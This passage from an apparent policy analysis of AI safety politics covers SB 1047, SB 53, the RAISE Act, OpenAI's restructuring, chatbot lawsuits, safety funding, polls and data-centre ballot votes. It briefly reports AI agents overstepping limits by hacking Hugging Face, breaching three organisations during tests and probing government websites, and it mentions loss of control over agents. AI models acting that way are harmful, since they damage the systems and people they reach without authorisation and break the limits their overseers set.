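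The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), its main provisions would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cloud companies would have had to check customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A developer could have been fined up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation that caused harm, or about $10 million for a model just over the cost threshold.

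Over the next two years, legislators and governors removed most of this from the bill and its successors.

| Step | Dropped or weakened | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division; fines where there was no harm or imminent risk; liability for perjury; uniform pricing rules | Anthropic asked for all four; start-ups, larger companies and open-source developers also lobbied for changes |
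| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | The whole bill, including audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the checks on cloud customers | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, business associations and some Democrats in Congress |
| SB 53 amendments, September 2025 | Audits from 2030; fines above $1 million (the limit had been $10 million); the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered; protection for contractors who report dangers; publication of risk assessments for internal use | "Opposition concerns", according to the committee, which does not match changes to opponents |
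| RAISE amendments, agreed December 2025, signed March 2026 | Fines of $10 million and $30 million, now $1 million and $3 million; a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor Hochul |

The first round of changes followed a July 2024 letter in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent a catastrophe, so the state should make developers publish a safety plan without prescribing its contents. It also argued that a developer should share the liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

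Wiener accepted much of this. Nathan Calvin explained the changes on behalf of one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but gave its three most important tasks to an existing state agency and kept a supervisory board. Wiener turned down several other requests, keeping the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

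The concessions won over few other opponents. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day as Anthropic's second letter. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill fundamentally flawed and beyond repair. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) released a letter that acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems.

Researchers also disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it, but academic AI researchers from across the University of California signed a statement calling its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (CalChamber Alert, 2024) publicised the statement. A governor could therefore cite eminent scientists in support of either signing or vetoing the bill.

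The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 9, and Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main stated objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This can't be the whole explanation, since a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies. The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 requires much less of developers.

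### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so companies could hardly dismiss the group as activists. The group's June 2025 report still recommended much of what the bill's supporters wanted, including public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, wider whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

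Wiener built SB 53 on this report. Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. More than 50 organisations registered support, including the state's union federation, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media (which campaigns on children and technology) and the University of California. The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025 and the Assembly 45 to 7 in September, according to the California Legislature.

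Both sides quoted the report. Business associations cited its warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, pointing out that small companies can build dangerous models. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the audits, even though the report had stressed independent evaluation. The report helped get a law passed, but legislators overrode some of its recommendations in the final negotiations.

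These amendments appeared on 5 September, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later. SB 53 included several things the company had failed to get in 2024: a 15-day deadline for incident reports, no whistleblower protection for contractors and no checks on cloud customers. But the law left out the most costly part of Anthropic's proposal, making developers share liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic obtained these changes, because other companies wanted them too.

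SB 53 is stricter than the amended SB 1047 in one respect. A large developer can be fined for ignoring its own safety framework even if nobody is harmed, while the 2024 bill allowed fines only after harm or an imminent risk. Some of SB 1047's lost provisions have since returned in other measures. Illinois' law requires audits, and California's officials proposed both audits and a shutdown power in November 2026. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that advocates keep their proposals ready until a crisis creates an opening, and SB 1047 seems to have served as such a proposal.

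### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with much larger fines than California's. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it through a second law, called a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide, and a veto would have left the sponsors without a law. She signed the act on 19 December. According to Mondaq, legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March.

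The amendment brought the act close to SB 53, but its supporters kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. They also gained public transparency reports and a new office with rule-making power, which may eventually matter more than the fines they gave up.

### What researchers tell regulators

Independent researchers and civil society groups can also submit evidence to federal agencies, which generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before deciding. Critics of this system worry about "information capture", in which companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than anyone else can.

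Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, measured who supplies evidence in these comments. They found 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that led to a government response such as a report or guidance. These drew 13,698 comments. They discarded duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), which left 2,664.

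A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. It identified them fairly accurately when the researchers checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They classified the sources and used regression to compare types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and between the topics on which agencies had asked for comments.

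| Commenter | All citations, relative to a business | Research articles, relative to a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | About 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | About 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

These results count against the simplest version of information capture, since businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. Among the study's 779 commenters, the 38 that cited their own work most made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society organisations, more than from any other category. About 42% of citations to research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not clearly differ between types of commenter.

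The study can't show whether any of this evidence influenced a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation, leaving no outcome to measure. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, gives reason for doubt. It found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Counting citations may also underrate what companies contribute, because AI developers publish many of their technical reports on their own websites, and the study counts most websites separately from research articles. A long list of citations also doesn't make a group an "honest broker", the paper's term for an expert who gives officials more options to choose from. A campaigner could cite 50 papers that all support one conclusion, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. Companies can also lobby,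 testify and talk to officials privately, so a thin written comment may just mean they prefer other channels.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Civil society groups had more direct influence when a developer needed official approval. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. In December 2024 the company announced that its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control. OpenAI's investors wanted the restructuring done quickly, and SoftBank could halve its planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not finish it by the end of 2025.

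Two groups approached the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, about the company's restructuring plan. Several dozen Californian charities, led by the San Francisco Foundation, mainly wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive full value for its assets. The other group, which included Hinton, law professors and former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They wanted the nonprofit to keep control so that someone with a duty to the public could still overrule investors. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the plan, so the decision can't be credited to the two groups alone.

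The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 on conditions that included several safety terms:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require precautions, including a halt to a model's release.
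- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The terms on appointments, the committee's chair and advance notice are the easiest to enforce because an outsider can readily tell whether OpenAI has complied. The duty to put the mission first is binding, but a breach would be hard to prove because directors can usually give a safety reason for a decision that also makes money. The committee can halt a release but isn't required to, so it breaks no promise by approving a dangerous model in good faith. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which makes a confrontation between the two less likely.

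California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding, not a court judgment, so Attorney General Bonta would have to sue over a breach. The groups that campaigned for the terms generally can't sue in his place, although California lets an attorney general authorise a private party to bring a case about a charity. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack makes two claims, neither for breach of the memorandum. OpenAI was only testing the agents that carried out the attack, so stopping a release would not have prevented it.

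Most of the attorneys general's leverage ended with their approval. Few other developers started as charities, so campaigners can't easily repeat this success elsewhere.

### Bereaved families and chatbot companies

Families can sue AI developers without an official's permission. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the role-playing chatbot Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The nonprofit Tech Justice Law Project and a specialist law firm represented her. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, brought a similar case against OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and more families followed. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

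The first important ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. She allowed claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also left Google in the case as an alleged supplier of components, so liability might extend beyond the company that runs a chatbot. The ruling does not bind other courts, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any jury could decide their cases.

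While the cases were under way, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. These changes were voluntary, so the companies could reverse them, but doing so would make it harder to defend a lawsuit over a later injury.

California met part of the families' demands with SB 243, a law Garcia testified for. Since January 2026, companies that offer "companion" chatbots in the state have had to keep a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and suggest regular breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that SB 53 does not give the public. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. He had similarly vetoed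 SB 1047 before signing SB 53.

Lawsuits are much less effective against catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs can claim damages only after an injury, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which is one argument for audits and other duties that apply before harm occurs.

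### Dependence on a few technology fortunes

Much of the money for this work comes from a handful of people. The largest funder of AI safety work has been Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which later received a very large cryptocurrency donation from Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

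Critics therefore suspect that safety groups serve their donors. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in 2023 that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy was placing AI advisers in congressional offices. Some of his interviewees feared these advisers would steer Congress towards rules that favoured the leading laboratories. A related worry is that donors can change a group's priorities without corrupt intent. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis has described how a foundation's money helped move the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, from its campaign against racial violence towards education in the 1920s. Relying on a few donors is also risky. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed many AI safety projects until it collapsed in November 2022.

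Defenders reply that public-interest groups have nearly always needed patrons. The political scientist Jack Walker found in a 1983 study of American interest groups that most citizen groups had started with outside money, as Olson's theory would predict. The safety groups have also taken positions that would hurt their donors' investments. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic, and the sponsors of SB 1047 kept provisions that Anthropic wanted removed.

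The reply is a strong answer to the charge that these groups are fronts for Anthropic, but a weaker one to the worry about priorities, because a small circle of donors still influences which dangers professional lobbyists work on. Relying on a few donors also makes the groups easy for opponents to attack. During its litigation with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, looking for evidence that he was behind them. Calvin, who had moved to Encode, denied that Musk funded the group and wrote that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53.

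### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Other researchers and campaigners object to the priority given to catastrophic risk. A briefing on Mondaq notes that SB 53 concentrates on such risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. When the Future of Life Institute called for its pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, responded that focusing on hypothetical dangers distracts from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Some of these critics also think talk of dangerously powerful AI serves as advertising for the companies.

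Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI's threat to human existence made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments did not cover legislators or donors, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two.

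People also disagree about whether the two groups should work together. Anton Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that alliances had damaged the case for safety rules. For example, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, which let opponents present the bill as an attempt to slow AI down for the union's own benefit. He also thought safety groups had pushed for binding rules too early, when the costs were obvious but the harms were hypothetical, and should have concentrated on building government institutes with technical expertise.

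California's change of direction after the hacking incidents suggests Leicht was right that tangible harm would make rules easier to pass. His alternative has been less successful. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name in 2025 and changed its mission. Meanwhile, early campaigns for binding rules had left California with an expert report, a law and a tested draft of stronger measures.

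The policy analyst Lam Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, took the opposite view of alliances. She pointed to SB 53 as a compromise that gave each camp something, and to the defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws as evidence that unlikely partners can win together. The supporters of SB 53 did include unions, privacy campaigners and children's groups as well as organisations focused on preventing human extinction. But the bill was also much weaker than SB 1047, which may explain its easier passage better than the range of its supporters does.

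SB 53 also shows how a bill can hold such a coalition together. It provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The cluster has little to do with preventing catastrophes, but Economic Security California Action and others had wanted it since SB 1047. The consortium that plans it has three seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists and consumer or public-interest advocates, although the consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature.

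## Voters and local communities

Polls show that most people support AI safety laws, as campaigners point out. But majority support doesn't guarantee salience, which is how much voters notice and care about an issue, or power, which is the ability to make an official or a company act. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters had all three on one AI issue, data centres, which house the chips that AI models run on. They won dozens of local votes on where companies may build, but very little on how developers train or test models.

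### What people want and how much they care

Large majorities of Americans favour regulating AI and oppose having data centres nearby. The table below starts with two national polls on regulation, by Gallup and the Pew Research Center. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports Gallup's later question on data centres, and The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents a survey by academic researchers. The November figures come from NBC's exit poll, as reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* and by NDTV Profit.

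| Poll | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024, published 2025 | 5,410 US adults | Do you worry more that the government will regulate AI too little or too much? | 58% too little, 21% too much |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Gallup, May 2026 | US adults | Do you oppose a data centre in your area? | About 70% yes |
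| The Conversation, August 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Do you oppose data centres in your community? | 65% yes |
| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | 76% yes |
| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds more harm |
| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |

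Gallup's 2025 question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, slower development, but it doesn't specify what the rules would require or who would have to obey them. Results also depend on wording. In an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Only 57% supported legal restrictions and power caps in an Ohio Northern University poll released the same month (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*). The ban is the stricter policy, so its higher support probably reflects how the questions were worded.

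In the last row of the table, a total of 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This doesn't mean that AI decided the election, because a voter could give the same answer about several other issues. The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked a different question, and AI came last in its list of what drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both figures can be right if many voters take AI into account but very few vote on it alone. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women told CBS News (2026) that the cost of living was crucial.

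NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so its results don't distinguish fear of a rogue model from fear of higher electricity bills. The August survey is more helpful because it let people explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

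### Why a majority in a poll seldom becomes a rule

Suppose 80 of every 100 voters want a safety law, but only one would switch votes over it. A legislator who blocks the law loses that vote to her opponent, cutting her margin by two points. She may worry about this in a close race, but most seats in Congress aren't close, and donors who oppose the law can help her win other votes to make up the loss. Most of the 80 will never learn what she did, particularly if she only removed an audit requirement or lowered a fine in committee.

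*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. After controlling for the other two groups' preferences, it found that average citizens had almost no influence on the outcome. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. Average citizens therefore often get the policy they want, though perhaps because more influential groups want it too.

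Voters also choose the people who write and enforce the rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorney general elections matter for AI safety because voters in California, New York and Illinois elect the attorneys general who enforce the frontier laws, and can remove one who never sues.

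AI probably explains only part of these results. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers adjusted for partisanship and ideology. But some voters may have come to oppose data centres because Democratic candidates campaigned against them. CBS News described the election as largely a rejection of President Trump, and Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio Northern poll, told FOX 2 Detroit that it is hard to show that data centres directly caused candidates' defeats.

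### The incidents of summer 2026

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event can push a neglected problem onto the political agenda.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition, because the public depended on companies to reveal them. Anthropic's tests, for example, dated back to April.

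The polls provide little evidence that the incidents changed people's minds. About 70% of Americans opposed a local data centre in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, and 65% to 76% did in later polls. The differences could easily come from wording and sampling. Support for safety rules was already high in 2025. NDTV Profit attributes growing concern in 2026 to both the hacks and the backlash against construction, whose effects are hard to separate. To measure the effect of the incidents, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after the disclosures.

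Legislation offers somewhat better evidence of an effect, although serious bills came before the public knew about the attack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to June. It already included audits, incident reports and a federal power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Illinois' governor had also signed SB 315 by then.

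Several later proposals closely match the summer's incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, includes the ability to access secured systems without permission in its definition of superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose liability for developers and operators whose agents hack someone, while Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report a loss of control over agents. California's proposed shutdown power also followed the incidents. The incidents probably influenced which rules legislators proposed more than whether they wanted rules.

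No federal law on frontier AI had followed by 1 December. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to advise Congress quickly when systems malfunction. But the new majorities take office only in January, and any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

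### How consent to a site becomes leverage

Residents can stop a data centre without waiting for Congress, because some of the permissions its builder needs are local. The builder is often a property firm that leases space to an AI developer.

Zoning is usually the most important local control on data centres. If a city has zoned land for farming, the council must rezone it before anyone can build a data centre there, and in many places residents can collect signatures to force a public vote on that decision. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four zoning changes for data centres, each by about 80%, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

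Most towns have less control over a data centre's electricity, because a utility company connects the centre under rules that state and federal regulators set. Residents can ask those regulators to make data centres pay for new power lines, but normally can't refuse a connection unless their town owns the utility. A local water supplier can sometimes limit how much water a data centre uses or require it to cool its chips with recycled water.

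Councils can also withhold tax relief. Under tax increment financing, a city pays for a project's roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax the project generates. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring a public vote on any tax increment financing district worth more than $10 million (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)).

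A town's veto is worth only as much as the builder would lose by going elsewhere. If a site in Ohio is worth $300 million more to a builder than its best alternative in Indiana, the Ohio town can obtain concessions that cost the builder up to $300 million. If it asks for more, the builder will choose Indiana. When many towns refuse, builders have worse alternatives, so the remaining towns can obtain more.

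Local campaigns avoid much of Olson's collective-action problem, because a family living next to a data centre's cooling fans has a strong reason to attend a council meeting. Environmental harm also seems to motivate people more than possible catastrophe does. In a Social Change Lab randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, those who read about AI's environmental harms were the most willing to act, and those who read about human extinction were the least willing.

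### The votes of November 2026

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 41 local contests over data centres on 3 November, and opponents of development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review requirement. Crowell & Moring therefore overstate the count when they report that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres.

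Other sources give different totals. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that opponents won 44 of the 45 votes with completed counts. Its figures come from a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes advisory questions and votes on agreements with builders. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites Ballotpedia's count for the whole year up to 4 November, in which opponents won 46 of 47 decided measures. All the counts show overwhelming opposition, but some of the votes are not binding.

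The most common approach was to cap electricity use (National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). The usual limit of 25 megawatts allows most ordinary data centres but excludes very large ones. Other communities required voter approval for big projects or paused construction for as little as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta.

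Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures were started by citizens rather than officials. It also cites a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly true, the votes are a striking example of voters' concern about an issue outweighing campaign spending.

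The measures will stop fewer projects than their number suggests. State law often gives a builder with final approval a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), projects in the state that have permits or are under construction will probably go ahead largely as planned. In Monterey Park, California, the builder had withdrawn before residents voted for a ban. The vote still mattered because, as a campaigner told Governing, it prevents a later council from reversing the ban.

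The value of blocked and delayed projects is large but uncertain. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, of which only $18 billion was blocked. Campaigners have since quoted totals of more than $156 billion for 2025 and another $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Such figures use a project's announced price, but the project may never have found financing. They also include projects that companies move to another county and still build. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* quotes a property analyst who thought opposition was slowing the market and making some builders rethink their sites.

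Restrictions on new data centres may even help companies that have already built them. National Law Review notes that existing data centres face less new competition when it is harder to add capacity, so their owners may be able to charge higher rents. Residents may be unintentionally giving these owners the protection from competitors that Stigler thought industries sought from government.

### Residents, builders and construction workers

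Affordability was central to the Ohio campaigns. Residents told WVXU that they already had to make hard choices with their money and feared higher electricity bills. They also worried about noise, pollution and water, and complained that officials had not kept them informed. Capital B places the dispute in a longer struggle over polluting industry in Black neighbourhoods, including the campaign against xAI's data centre in Memphis. On this view, residents deserve a say over what gets built near them as well as protection from its pollution. Residents can make all of these arguments without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she does not oppose AI in general.

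Builders reply that towns are turning away jobs, investment and tax revenue. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. That figure overstates the local benefit, since much of the money buys chips made elsewhere, but property taxes can matter a lot to a small town. Earlier in 2026, more people thought data centres would help local tax revenue than hurt it, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

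The electricians' union opposes moratoriums because construction workers want the jobs. Many of the people who would build a large campus live outside the town that votes on it, so a local referendum tends to underrepresent their interests.

### What communities get in return

Residents can negotiate a community benefits agreement instead of refusing a project. In this contract, the builder makes specific promises, and local groups usually agree to support the project or at least not to fight it. A well-known early example, from 2001, for a sports and entertainment district in Los Angeles, included local hiring, living wages, affordable housing and parks. Agreements on data centres more often deal with noise, water, electricity costs and payments to local services. If the contract specifies who may enforce it and what happens after a breach, it can pass all four tests for a binding duty.

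Saline Township in Michigan shows what a small community can obtain from a project tied to a frontier developer. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone farmland for a data centre that Related Digital planned to build for OpenAI and Oracle. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled the next month, and Related Digital promised about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, along with limits on noise and water use. A judge approved the settlement, so the company could be in contempt of court if it breaks these promises. But the township lost its power to block the project, and the settlement does not cover how OpenAI tests the models that will run there.

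After the November votes, OpenAI said it would pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and introduce environmental plans, FOX 2 Detroit reports. A data centre trade group also announced a voluntary pledge. Both promises respond to voters' complaints, but neither becomes binding until a town or regulator writes it into a contract, permit or electricity tariff.

### From sites to models

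A town with a veto over a data centre could in theory use it to impose a safety duty, by approving the site only if every company that trained frontier models there submitted to outside audits. But National Law Review sorts the November measures by power demand, scale and land use, community input, incentives and timing, and none of these categories concerns how companies train or test models.

The law makes such a condition difficult to impose. The frontier laws in California and Illinois restrict local rules. American cities may also use zoning only to deal with the effects of land use, and when a permit requires a builder to give up land or money, the Supreme Court demands a close connection to the project's own effects (*Nollan*, 1987, and *Dolan*, 1994). A city can show that cooling fans make noise, but it would struggle to show that a building makes a model more likely to deceive its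 developer, since the developer could train the same model somewhere else.

A voluntary contract might avoid some of these problems. The builder could agree to lease only to AI developers that accept audits, and the town could sue if the builder broke that promise. But few towns could judge the quality of an audit, and a developer that disliked the terms could rent elsewhere. Most residents would also probably prefer lower bills to audits if they had to choose.

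States and Congress have more to bargain with. Senator Mark Warner's data centre bill, introduced in July 2026, would make tax benefits conditional on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring. Lawmakers could also make such benefits conditional on safety audits. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's proposed federal moratorium goes further, because it would last until national safeguards for AI are in place. It is the clearest attempt to exchange permission to build for rules on AI itself, but it has not passed.

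A permanent ban on large data centres leaves a community with less to bargain with. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants voters to amend the state constitution in 2027 to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts. If they did, officials could no longer offer developers large sites in return for audits unless voters amended the constitution again.

In some states voters could impose duties on developers directly, rather than through data centres. Californians can put a proposed law on the statewide ballot with about 547,000 valid signatures, which usually cost millions of dollars to collect. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough for a consumer privacy law. Legislators quickly passed their own version so that he would withdraw his. Two years later voters approved a stricter law that also created an agency to enforce it.

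## AI developers that support regulation

Some AI developers have asked for safety rules that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI endorsed Illinois' SB 315 in 2026, and both companies backed two more California bills that year. Legislators value such endorsements because they undercut the claim that a bill would ruin the industry. A company's reasons for endorsing a law matter because it usually also gets a say in the text.

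### Why a company might want to be bound

Competition, as well as concern about the risk, can lead an AI developer to support regulation. Concern is the most obvious motive, but it doesn't fully explain why a company would want a law, because a worried company could be careful without one.

A law requiring safety tests can benefit AI developers that would not run them voluntarily. Suppose two developers would each earn $1 billion from a new model. Thorough testing delays release and costs each of them $100 million if both do it. If only one tests, it loses $400 million because customers go to its rival, which gains $300 million. Each company also values the testing of each model at $100 million, whether the model is its own or its rival's, because an accident at either company would hurt both. Each ends up with $1 billion if neither tests and the equivalent of $1.1 billion if both do. But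 whatever its rival does, a company is $300 million better off skipping the tests, so neither will test unless the law requires both to.

AI developers may also support regulation out of self-interest. A company may want one national rule because it is cheaper to follow than many different state laws, or it may want protection from lawsuits in exchange for meeting a standard. It may also want to burden smaller competitors. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for one that takes in $20 million.

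A company can have several of these motives at once, and it will mention only the respectable ones in public. The provisions it supports are better evidence of its motives than its statements are.

| Motive | What the company should favour | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Duties beyond its current practice, even at a cost to itself | Support only for what it already does |
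| Fear that rivals will undercut it | Strict, enforceable duties on every strong rival | Indifference to whether anyone enforces the rules |
| One national rule | Identical state laws, or a federal law that replaces them | Support for stricter rules in single states |
| Liability protection | A legal defence for companies that comply | Opposition to such a defence |
| Raising rivals' costs | Fixed costs or licences that small companies must also bear | Support for exempting small companies |

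### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, many of which he thought needlessly expensive. He expected industry to welcome his help, but he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

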